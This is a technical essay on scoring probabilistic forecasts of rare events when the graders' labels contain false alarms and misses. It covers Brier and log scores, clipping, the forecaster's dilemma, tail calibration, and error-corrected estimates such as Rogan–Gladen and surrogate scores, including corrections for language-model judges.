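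Spreading the checks more evenly makes the estimate steadier. In a simulation with 5,000 patients, Cronin and Vickers estimated how well a test separated the sick from the healthy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75. When they checked 10% of the patients, and the chance of being checked rose from 0.6% for the lowest test results to 34% for the highest, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. Checking the same number of patients with chances between 6% and 14% narrowed that range to 0.68 to 0.82. When they checked 60% of the patients but almost nobody with a low result, the range was 0.55 to 0.82. An auditor should therefore keep a good share of the checks for items that nobody suspects, and report the range of possible values with the weighted estimate.

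### Labels that hurt a favored forecaster

Weights can correct for uneven re-checking only if every label had a known, nonzero chance of being re-checked. That condition rarely holds when people pick out labels that look wrong to them, and those labels are often the ones that contradict a forecaster they trust.

Suppose Alice says 90% and Bob says 10% on each of 200 questions. The event happens in half of them, so neither forecaster is better. The grader makes five mistakes in each direction, which leaves 100 labels of 1 and 100 of 0. Alice's colleagues then re-check every label of 0, because those labels hurt her score, and correctly change five of them to 1. The record now has 105 events and 95 non-events, so Alice appears to be the better forecaster. The five mistakes in her favor remain because nobody re-checked the labels of 1.

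In its guidance on diagnostic studies, the US FDA warns against one version of this practice, re-checking only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers settle the nine disagreements with a definitive test and correct the older test's results where it was wrong, which raises agreement to 99.5%. But the new test is right about only 96.4% of the patients, because both tests were wrong on seven whom nobody re-checked. Re-checking only disagreements can never lower the agreement, and the FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would raise it (in this example, to about 98%).

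Auditors must therefore choose which labels to re-check without regard to whose forecast a correction would help. As with removing disputed questions, it helps to fix the rule in advance and have someone who can't see the forecasts apply it. If the audit has to treat high and low forecasts separately, for example to find mistakes that a forecaster and grader share, positive and negative labels in each group both need a known chance of selection, and the results need to be weighted to account for those chances.

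The first grader can also look more accurate than it is if an expert re-checks the items labeled 1 and a cheaper method covers the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and gives the example of a study of blood clots in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

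Two-stage grading follows the rule about forecasts, because only the first grader's label decides which items get a second look. But the second look can only remove events from the record, so any events the first grader missed stay missed, which favors forecasters who gave low probabilities. The remedy is to check a random sample of the remaining labels too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to calculate error rates for the medical version of this design, in which researchers re-check every disagreement between two tests and a random sample of the agreements. Bosse and colleagues sampled from all of their questions, not just those on which their agents disagreed, so their audit could also catch mistakes that all the agents made.

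## Choosing a scoring rule when some labels are wrong

Re-checking rarely removes every wrong label, so an analyst usually has to score some forecasts against wrong labels. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the label, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty ranks higher. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the label, so a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the label is 1 and 0.01 if it is 0. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome, so the penalties for the same forecast are 2.3 and 0.11. Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the true probability of whatever outcome the analyst scores. When labels can be wrong, this is the probability that the label will be 1, which can differ from the probability that the event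 will happen.

### The best-scoring forecast is the recorded rate

If a label is 1 with probability *q* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *f* = *q*. This is the formula from the comparison with market prices, with the recorded rate *q* in place of the true rate *p*. The expected log score is −*q* ln *f* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope in *f* is (*f* − *q*) / [*f*(1 − *f*)], which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so this score is also smallest at *f* = *q*. By definition, every proper rule's expected score is minimized there, so *p* affects the score-minimizing forecast only through *q*.

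In the chatbot example, *p* is 0.1% and *q* is about 2.1%. The table gives the average penalties for a forecaster who says 0.1%, which is correct, and for one who says 2.1%.

| Forecast | Brier, true labels | Brier, recorded labels | Log, true labels | Log, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0209 | 0.008 | 0.146 |
| 2.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0205 | 0.025 | 0.102 |

Under both rules, the correct forecaster wins with the true labels but loses with the recorded ones. Grading more conversations would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

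Weather forecasts are also scored against observations that are sometimes wrong. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and so can favor the worse forecaster. Ferro uses tornado forecasting as an example, and *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* also cites tornado spotting as a source of wrong observations, along with pilots' reports of ice on aircraft. A tornado that nobody sees may go unreported, and a spotter can mistake another cloud for a tornado. Suppose that spotters in a remote area miss half of all tornadoes and never report a false one. Forecasters there would score best by forecasting half the true probability, which understates the danger.

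Ferro adds that changes in the quality of the observations can hide real changes in forecasting skill. If the chatbot's reviewer became more careful and the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 1%, the Brier score of the forecaster who always says 0.1% would fall from 0.021 to 0.011. This would look like a large improvement, although the forecasts hadn't changed. (Ferro's remedy is a class of "error-corrected" scores, which need known error rates.)

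Observation error also distorts the scoring of forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) gives an artificial example in which the true values have a variance of 2 and the observations a variance of 3. A forecast with the right spread then looks too narrow, just as a calibrated forecaster looks overconfident when some yes-or-no labels are wrong.

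### Brier and log scores at the low end

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event has a 0.1% chance, forecasting 0.01% instead of 0.1% raises the expected penalty by (0.001 − 0.0001)², which is less than one millionth. Forecasting 60% for an event with a 50% chance raises it by 0.01, about 12,000 times as much. Under the log score, the increase from the 60% forecast is only about 15 times the increase from the 0.01% forecast.

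This matters when a benchmark mixes common and rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the other questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who just predicts the base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.1.

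*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score is too lenient towards forecasts of zero. If an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.25%, because zero is closer in absolute terms. Most people would call 0.25% a decent estimate and zero a failure. The paper concludes that nobody should trust the Brier score to choose between forecasts, but this goes too far, since the correct forecast of 0.1% still beats both. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous, which is usually not the case for catastrophes.

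The log score responds to ratios between probabilities, so it is the natural choice for someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for that purpose. Its advantage is modest if all the events are equally rare. Suppose 10,000 correctly labeled conversations have a true event rate of 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 0.01%. The correct forecaster wins under the Brier score if the sample contains at least 6 events, and under the log score if it contains at least 4. The wrong forecaster therefore wins by chance about 7% of the time under the Brier score and about 1% under the log score.

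But the log score also penalizes a single false alarm by the grader heavily. The penalty is 6.9 if the forecast was 0.1% and 13.8 if it was one in a million. If the forecast was zero, the penalty is infinite, so one grading mistake permanently puts that forecaster last. Misses have the same effect on forecasts near 100%. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. Forecasting that rate instead of 0.1% reduces the penalty by only about 0.001 on each non-event, but adds 6.9 on each false alarm. The correct forecaster therefore scores worse than the one who says 0.1% if the grader raises more than about one false alarm per 6,900 conversations. A few large penalties can also dominate the average, and Bessac and Naveau warn that a mean score can be misleading when the scores are highly skewed.

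For any two forecasts, there is a recorded rate at which the ranking switches. The lower forecast wins if the recorded rate is below it, and the higher forecast wins if the recorded rate is above. For the Brier score, the switching point is halfway between the two forecasts. For the log score, when both forecasts are small, it is close to

(*f*₂ − *f*₁) / ln(*f*₂/*f*₁),

which is always below the halfway point. With forecasts of 0.1% and 2.1%, the ranking switches at 1.1% under the Brier score and at 0.66% under the log score. When the true rate is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of about 1% is enough to reverse the Brier ranking, and about 0.56% is enough to reverse the log ranking.

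Distinguishing a forecast of 0.01% from one of 0.1% takes much cleaner labels. If the true rate is 0.01%, the false alarm rate must be below about 0.045% for the Brier score to rank the two forecasts correctly, and below about 0.029% for the log score. At the chatbot reviewer's false alarm rate of 2%, the 0.1% forecast scores better under both rules, whichever forecast is correct.

### Clipping, capping and weighting

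Forecasters can protect themselves against expensive labeling mistakes by clipping, which means raising every forecast below some level *t* to *t* and lowering every forecast above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. Paleka and colleagues work out the best level for the log score in a simple case. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader flips each label with the same probability η. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets an expected log score of ½ + η. One who clips at *t* gets

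½ + η − *t*(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − *t*),

which is lowest at *t* = 2η/(1 + 2η). With a 2% error rate, the best level is 3.8%, and a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance should report 3.8%. The level is so high because it replaces all forecasts between 0 and 3.8% with one number, and the best single number is the average recorded rate for that group.

The score improves only slightly in this case, from 0.5200 to 0.5192, because few of the true probabilities are extreme. The gain would be much larger on a set of rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a search-based system that resolved forecasting questions, which corresponds to clipping levels of about 2% to 9%. Reporting *q* for each question would score better still, but the forecaster would need to know the grader's error rates.

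Incentives improve if the analyst does the clipping instead. Suppose the analyst announces that every forecast below 3% will count as 3%. With both error rates at 2%, an event with a 0.1% chance has a recorded rate of 2.1%. The forecaster would like to be scored on 2.1%, but the closest available value is 3%. An honest forecast of 0.1% already counts as 3%, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. This holds for true probabilities up to about 1%, where the recorded rate reaches 3%. Between about 1% and 50%, forecasters can still gain by reporting the recorded rate instead of the true probability. Clipping also gives forecasts of 2%, 0.1% and one in a million the same score, so the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between them.

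Capping the penalty has a much worse effect, although it looks similar. Suppose the analyst uses the log score but caps the penalty at 4.6, the penalty for a forecast of 1% when the event happens. Below 1%, lowering the forecast doesn't increase the penalty if the label is 1 and slightly reduces it if the label is 0, so the best forecast in that range is zero. Zero is also the best forecast for anyone who expects a recorded rate below about 2.7%. In the chatbot example, a forecast of zero would get an expected penalty of 0.097, compared with 0.102 for a forecast of 2.1%. The Brier score is a better choice for an analyst who wants a limited penalty, because it never exceeds 1 and is still proper.

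Weighting is an attempt to stop the many non-events from dominating the average. If the analyst multiplies the penalty by *w* whenever the label is 1, the best forecast under either rule becomes

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With perfect labels and a weight of 100, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance gets the best expected score by forecasting 9.1%. With the chatbot reviewer's labels, the best forecast is 68%. In general, a proper rule stops being proper if its penalties are multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reviews this result.

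An analyst can weight some questions more heavily than others without giving forecasters a reason to misreport, as long as the weights depend only on the question and are fixed before anyone knows the outcome. For example, questions about mass-casualty events can count ten times as much as questions about elections. But any labeling mistakes on the mass-casualty questions will also count ten times as much.

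### The forecaster's dilemma

The extreme form of weighting is to score only the cases in which a disaster happened. Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma, because always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score on every case that is scored.

They demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know in advance and a larger part that nobody can predict. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and makes the best use of it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but shifts every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives their average log scores.

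| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but came first when only the extreme outcomes counted. But when the perfect forecaster could predict most of the variation in outcomes, the extremist lost on the extreme ones too.

Public judgments of forecasters are often based only on disasters that happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues also mention the attention that economists received after the 2008 financial crisis for having predicted it. Neither case shows how often the same people would have warned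 of disasters that never came.

Wrong labels make this kind of selection even less fair. Of the 210 conversations recorded as dangerous in the chatbot example, about 200 are harmless. An analyst who scored only those 210 would mostly penalize forecasters for correctly giving harmless conversations a low probability of danger.

Grouping cases by forecast, as a calibration table does, doesn't create the dilemma, and neither does choosing questions about rare events before the outcomes are known. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) choose questions this way in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses simulated worlds. They replayed a city-building game 1,000 times from the same point and used the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability. This gave them 940 questions about events with estimated probabilities of up to 5%, averaging 1.5%. They scored the forecasts against those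 probabilities, using the log score for rare events and the Brier score for the middle range.

All 24 language models in the test overestimated the rare events, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%. None beat a constant forecast of 5%, although that comparison is a little unfair because the constant was chosen knowing that no probability in the set was higher. The prompts also told the models to expect scoring by the Brier score, which gives them less reason to be careful with low probabilities.

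The simulation removes the grader's errors, but its 1,000 replays are too few to estimate very small probabilities accurately. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in those replays. If it never occurs, the question drops out of the rare-event set, and if it occurs once, its estimated probability is 0.1%, ten times too high.

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as rainfall or inflation, statisticians have developed weighted scores that emphasize extreme values and are still proper. One of them, the censored likelihood score, scores the full forecast when the outcome is above a threshold, and otherwise scores only the probability that the forecast gave to staying below it. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, such scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again. But so did the ordinary log score, and in several of their tests it detected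 the better forecast at least as reliably. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted scores help when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. This debate makes no difference for a yes-or-no event, because the only thing to observe above the threshold is that the event happened, so the censored likelihood score reduces to the ordinary log score.

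### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, give another reason not to rely on scores alone. Earlier work had proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast that is wrong about the most extreme outcomes, and they show that using several rules together doesn't help. They propose checking the calibration of the extremes directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast and whether those that do are as large as forecast. A rainfall forecast might give the right chance of more than 50 mm in a day but badly underestimate how far above 50 mm the total could go.

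Only the frequency check applies to a yes-or-no event. It divides the number of recorded events by the sum of the forecasts, and a ratio near 1 is good. In the chatbot example, the ratio is 21 for the correct forecasts and 1 for forecasts of 2.1%, so the measurement floor limits tail calibration too.

Bad forecasts can also produce a ratio of 1 between predicted and observed events, even when every label is right. A forecaster might assign a 1% risk to 1,000 harmless conversations and zero to the other 9,000. That predicts 10 events in total, and 10 occur, but all of them are in the conversations assigned zero risk. Comparing the ratio across groups of conversations, or using a log score, would reveal the problem.

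Tail calibration is more useful when harm can be measured on a scale, such as the number of people hurt or the amount of money lost. The analyst can then check whether forecasts are right about moderately severe cases, which are more common than catastrophes, and whether severity beyond that level follows the predicted pattern. Extending the results to catastrophes requires assuming that the pattern continues.

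Good overall calibration does not guarantee calibration on extreme outcomes. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model on UK wind speeds, from simple statistical ones to flexible neural networks, and none was calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training improved forecasts of extreme winds but made the forecasts worse overall.

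### Which score to use

The choice of scoring rule depends on how the grader's false alarm rate *a* compares with the probabilities the analyst wants to tell apart. Suppose one forecast gives the correct probability *p*, another gives 2*p*, and the grader misses few events. The log score ranks the correct forecast higher only when *a* is below about 0.44*p*, and the Brier score only when *a* is below 0.5*p*. If the second forecast is 10*p* instead, the limits are about 2.9*p* for the log score and 4.5*p* for the Brier score. A grader that is too inaccurate for measuring a rate can therefore still be accurate enough to identify a forecast that is ten times too high.

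| Purpose | False alarm rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Rank forecasters on events with chances of 10% to 90% | Up to about 2%, with a similar miss rate | Brier score |
| Rank forecasters on rare events | Below about a tenth of the lowest probability of interest | Log score, on questions chosen in advance |
| Rank forecasters on rare events | Higher, but precisely known | Error-corrected score |
| Rank forecasters on rare events | Higher and uncertain | Log score, clipped by the analyst above the highest plausible recorded rate |
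| Check whether events happen as often as forecast | Well below the forecast | Calibration table, with the ratio of recorded to predicted events |

For events with true rates between 10% and 90%, grader error rates of 2% change the recorded rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Under the Brier score, a correct forecast of 10% could then score worse only than forecasts between 10% and about 13%. The log score would also work for most of these questions, but one careless forecast of 0.1% on a mislabeled question could outweigh many good ones. For rare events, a false alarm rate one-tenth of the true rate can give a forecast that is too high a better log score than the correct forecast, but only if it is no more than about 20% above the true rate.

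The clipped log score in the fourth row can't rank forecasts below the clipping level, and the analyst should say so when reporting it. If those are the forecasts that matter, the analyst needs better labels and should start by rechecking the recorded events.

The calibration check in the last row shouldn't be used to choose the better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten, but scores better under both the Brier and log rules.

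Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. If the Brier and log scores rank forecasters differently, the cause is often a few labels on very low or very high forecasts. The analyst should audit the labels before deciding which forecaster is better.

When false alarms are the main error, they raise the recorded rate, so they can only help the higher forecast. If the forecaster who said 2.1% beats the one who said 0.1%, false alarms may be the reason. They can't explain a win for the 0.1% forecast on a large sample, so in that case the analyst only needs to check that the grader isn't missing most of the events.

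## Correcting scores for a known error rate

An analyst who knows how often the grader errs can remove the errors' average effect without relabeling any items. When events are rare, the correction involves subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in the false alarm rate can cause a large relative error in the result.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The recorded rate is *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*p*. Solving for the true rate gives

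*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the chatbot example, the reviewer recorded 210 events in 10,000 conversations, and both error rates were 2%. The estimate is therefore (0.021 − 0.02) / 0.96, or 0.104%, compared with a true rate of 0.1%.

The number of recorded events has a standard deviation of about 14, so a different sample of 10,000 conversations could easily give a much worse estimate. Any count below 200 would give a negative estimate, and about a quarter of samples would have a count that low. A count of 195, for example, would give −0.05%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems.

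The usual response is to clip a negative estimate to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model judge, GPT-5.4, that classified pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. The judge's estimated false alarm rate was 3.2%, so any recorded rate below that became a corrected rate of zero. Such a zero means only that false alarms could explain the entire recorded rate. Clipping also biases averages upwards. Over many samples of 10,000 conversations, the clipped estimates would average about 0.12% instead of 0.1%. An analyst who combines several samples should therefore average the unclipped estimates, including the negative ones, and clip only the result.

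The formula is undefined when *a* + *m* = 1, because its denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a grader is equally likely to record an event whether or not one occurred, so its labels carry no information about the true rate.

Reweighting cannot recover the true rate when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that caught only about a fifth of failures in customer transactions handled by AI agents, and on one dataset the judge flagged none. The adjusted rule of three still gives an upper limit on the true rate, but the miss rate has to come from human checks. For a judge that catches a fifth of events, the limit is five times as high as for a perfect judge.

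### How uncertain the estimate is

The other problem that Izbicki and colleagues describe is that the formula treats the error rates as certain, when in practice they come from a limited audit. Lee and colleagues, in their paper on reporting the results of model judges, give an approximate variance that allows for this. If the record has *n* labels and the audit covered *n*₀ non-events and *n*₁ events, the variance of the estimate is about

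[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀ + *p*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₁] / (1 − *a* − *m*)².

The three terms in the numerator come from sampling error in the record, the audited non-events and the audited events. Suppose the audit of the chatbot's reviewer covered 1,000 non-events and 100 events. The standard error is then about 0.48 percentage points, nearly five times the true rate, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 1%. Because the audited non-events account for 90% of the variance, even an unlimited number of further conversations would reduce the standard error only to 0.46 points.

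Lee and colleagues' confidence interval adds small adjustments for limited samples. They tested it in simulations with a false alarm rate of 30%, a miss rate of 10%, 1,000 labels and an audit of 200 items. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at each of 21 rates from 0 to 100%. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few rates where false alarms and misses nearly cancel.

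A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful, so Lee and colleagues also ask whether human auditors should grade a random sample of the items directly instead of auditing the grader. They compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels, assuming that model labels are free and unlimited. For a grader with both error rates at 2%, auditing and correcting is better under their condition only when the true rate is between 2.2% and 97.8%. Those limits are almost exactly the measurement floor and ceiling. At a true rate of 0.1%, the variance of the corrected estimate is 21 times that of the direct one.

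### Correcting a forecaster's score

The same arithmetic works on single items. Define the corrected label as

*u* = (label − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*).

With both error rates at 2%, the correction changes a label of 1 to 1.021 and a label of 0 to −0.021. Neither value is a possible outcome, but the corrected labels average to 1 over real events and 0 over non-events. Their average over the whole record is the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

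When the outcome *y* is 0 or 1, the Brier score (*f* − *y*)² equals *f*² + (1 − 2*f*)*y*. Putting the corrected label in place of *y* gives an error-corrected Brier score. For a forecast of 0.1%, a recorded event scores about 1.019 and a recorded non-event about −0.021. Events make up 2.096% of the expected record, so the average is

0.02096 × 1.0188 − 0.97904 × 0.0208 ≈ 0.001,

which is the score that true labels would give. The uncorrected average was 0.021.

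Ferro developed scores of this kind for weather forecasts, with a general method for outcomes that fall into categories. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted theirs from machine-learning research on training with wrong labels. If *S*(*f*, 1) and *S*(*f*, 0) are the ordinary scores for an event and a non-event, their surrogate scores are

label 1: [(1 − *a*)*S*(*f*, 1) − *m* *S*(*f*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *m*)

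label 0: [(1 − *m*)*S*(*f*, 0) − *a* *S*(*f*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *m*).

Liu and Chen prove that the expected surrogate score equals the expected score against the true outcome. A proper scoring rule therefore stays proper for that outcome, so forecasters no longer gain by predicting the grader's mistakes.

The correction makes the score much noisier. For the 0.1% forecast, the corrected Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 per item, compared with 0.03 for true labels. Over 10,000 conversations the standard error is 0.0015, which is larger than the score being estimated. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in *a*. If the false alarm rate is really 2.1% and the analyst uses 2%, the average corrected score doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

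Comparisons between forecasters can be much more reliable than individual scores, because both forecasters are scored against the same labels and much of the noise cancels. The correct forecaster's expected advantage over the one who predicts 2.1% is 0.0004, with a standard error of only 0.00006 over 10,000 conversations. Correcting for a 2% false alarm rate when the real rate is 2.1% wouldn't change which forecaster scores better; the real rate would have to be nearly 3% for that to happen.

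Forecasts that are both far below the floor remain hard to tell apart. If the true rate is 0.01%, a forecast of 0.01% scores better than a forecast of 0.1% on 10,000 conversations only about 60% of the time, even if the analyst knows the error rates exactly. An error of 0.043 percentage points in the estimate of *a* is enough to make the 0.1% forecast score better on average.

The log score needs an extra precaution. When the corrected labels average less than zero, as they would in about a quarter of samples of 10,000 conversations, lowering a forecast always improves its corrected log score, without limit. A forecast of one in a trillion would then beat any sensible forecast. Hanada and Futami use a corrected log loss to recalibrate models and keep predictions away from 0 and 1 for this reason. Someone scoring forecasts could set a minimum allowed forecast in advance.

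### Correcting the calibration error

Hanada and Futami's noise-corrected ECE replaces the recorded labels in the usual ECE with corrected ones. In the chatbot example, this reduces the gap for the 0.1% forecasts from 2 to 0.004 percentage points.

With several annotators, the method corrects each one's labels separately and then combines them, giving more weight to annotators whose corrected labels are less noisy. It assumes that error rates don't vary with the forecast. When the error rates are unknown, it also assumes that annotators err independently of one another.

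Hanada and Futami prove a limit on the estimate's error. For a single grader it is

*Lh* + √[2(*M* ln 2 + ln(2/η))/*n*] / (1 − *a* − *m*) + *e* / (1 − *a* − *m*),

where *a* and *m* are the estimated error rates. The first term comes from grouping: *h* is the width of the widest group, and *L* is how quickly the forecaster's miscalibration can change from one forecast to the next. The second term is sampling error with *M* groups and *n* labels, where η is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The third comes from the error rates, with *e* the larger of the mistakes in *a* and *m*.

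With 10 groups, 10,000 labels, error rates of 2% and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the sampling term is 4.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 23 million labels. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound offers no assurance about forecasts of 0.1%. Narrower groups reduce the first term but increase the sampling term. With the best group width, and error rates known well enough, the total shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many.

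In Hanada and Futami's simulations, three annotators had false alarm rates of 8% to 18% and miss rates of 6% to 16%. Estimating these rates from the annotators' answers worked nearly as well as knowing them. But even with 8,000 examples, the corrected ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor was wrong by an average of 1.3 points. The ECE adds up the gaps between predicted and observed rates regardless of direction, so random gaps count as miscalibration instead of canceling.

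Recalibration gave stronger results. Hanada and Futami trained models on four datasets about income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending, then simulated unreliable annotators for the recalibration data. On the income data, the average calibration error against the original labels was 6.6 points before recalibration. Adjusting the predictions group by group to match the raw annotations raised the error to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to match corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. The result also depended on the method of adjustment. On the medical data, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the error from 10.7 points to 12.1.

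These simulated annotators made errors of the kind the method assumes. The animal and vehicle photographs were a harder test because real people labeled them, and the labelers' mistakes depended partly on the picture. Corrected recalibration improved the model against the reference labels, but the model's measured error against the raw annotations rose from 2.8 points to 4.3. An analyst who looked only at the raw annotations would have rejected the better version. Both outcomes are common in this dataset, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts near zero.

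### Estimating error rates without true labels

All of these corrections require *a* and *m*. When nobody has trustworthy labels, repeated gradings of the same items can sometimes supply both rates.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described the standard model in 1979. Suppose three graders label every item, and their mistakes are independent once the true outcome is fixed. Each item gets one of eight patterns of labels. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, the true rate and each grader's *a* and *m*. If all three graders do better than chance, the seven numbers determine the seven unknowns.

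Two graders provide only three independent numbers, too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the true rate and each grader's two error rates. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two graders are enough if they grade two groups of items with different true rates and each grader's error rates are the same in both groups. That gives six numbers for six unknowns. Hanada and Futami put items with low forecasts in one group and items with high forecasts in the other.

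Both methods rely on how often graders agree. If two graders err independently, the covariance between their labels within a group is

(1 − *a*₁ − *m*₁)(1 − *a*₂ − *m*₂) *p*(1 − *p*).

When events are rare, this is tiny. Suppose two reviewers with 2% error rates each grade the chatbot's 10,000 conversations. They would both flag about 14 conversations, compared with about 4 if their labels were unrelated. The only useful information in their agreement is that excess of about 9 conversations, which would vary by 3 or 4 through chance alone.

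Hui and Walter's method also needs two groups with different true rates, and for rare events those rates are nearly the same. If the true rates are 0.05% and 0.15%, the recorded rates differ by about 0.1 percentage points. With 5,000 conversations in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points, so the difference in true rates would be undetectable.

Mistakes that graders share distort the estimate even more. Suppose three reviewers grade the chatbot, and 40 harmless conversations mislead all of them, as in the earlier example where they share a fifth of their false alarms. All three will flag about 50 conversations, of which only about 10 are real events. The Dawid–Skene model cannot distinguish the real events from the shared false alarms. It would estimate a true rate of about 0.5%, five times too high, and a false alarm rate of 1.6% instead of 2%. The fit would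 look perfect despite this error, because with three graders the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent numbers.

Even under ideal conditions, the labels fit equally well if every 1 means 0 and every 0 means 1. To tell which reading is correct, the analyst needs one more fact, such as which outcome is more common, and this is easy to supply for rare events.

Liu and Chen use agreement in this way to score forecasters before any outcome is known. They treat another participant's report as the label, estimate its error rates from how often two and three participants agree, and apply the surrogate score. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes using surrogate scores in a US defense research program that asked people whether published social science findings would replicate. The program covered about 3,000 papers but planned only about 250 replications,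 so most forecasts would never have an outcome to be scored against.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested surrogate scores and four other peer-based scores on 14 collections of human forecasts. Averaging only the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores consistently improved accuracy over four existing methods of combining forecasts, and the choice of peer score made no significant difference. Peer scores can therefore find good forecasters on ordinary questions. They are much less trustworthy for a danger that most participants underestimate, because the label used to score each person then comes from someone who is likely to make the same mistake.

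### Corrections for model judges

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen estimate on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They treated the human votes as correct and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But on this benchmark, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for auditing and correcting its scores to beat direct human grading.

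Chen and colleagues found that other corrections for model judges make better use of the same human labels than the Rogan–Gladen estimate does. The simplest, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes a random sample graded by both people and the judge, measures how far the judge's average is from the human average, and subtracts that difference from the judge's overall rate. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human average and uses the judge's labels only as far as they help. They compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

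For rare events, PPI++ is safer mainly because it gives a poor judge's labels almost no weight. In the chatbot example, by the variance formula, unlimited labels from a judge with 2% error rates would reduce the variance of the estimate from a random human sample by only about 4.5%. The judge is far more useful for choosing which items people should check, as in two-stage grading. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, so they didn't test rare events.

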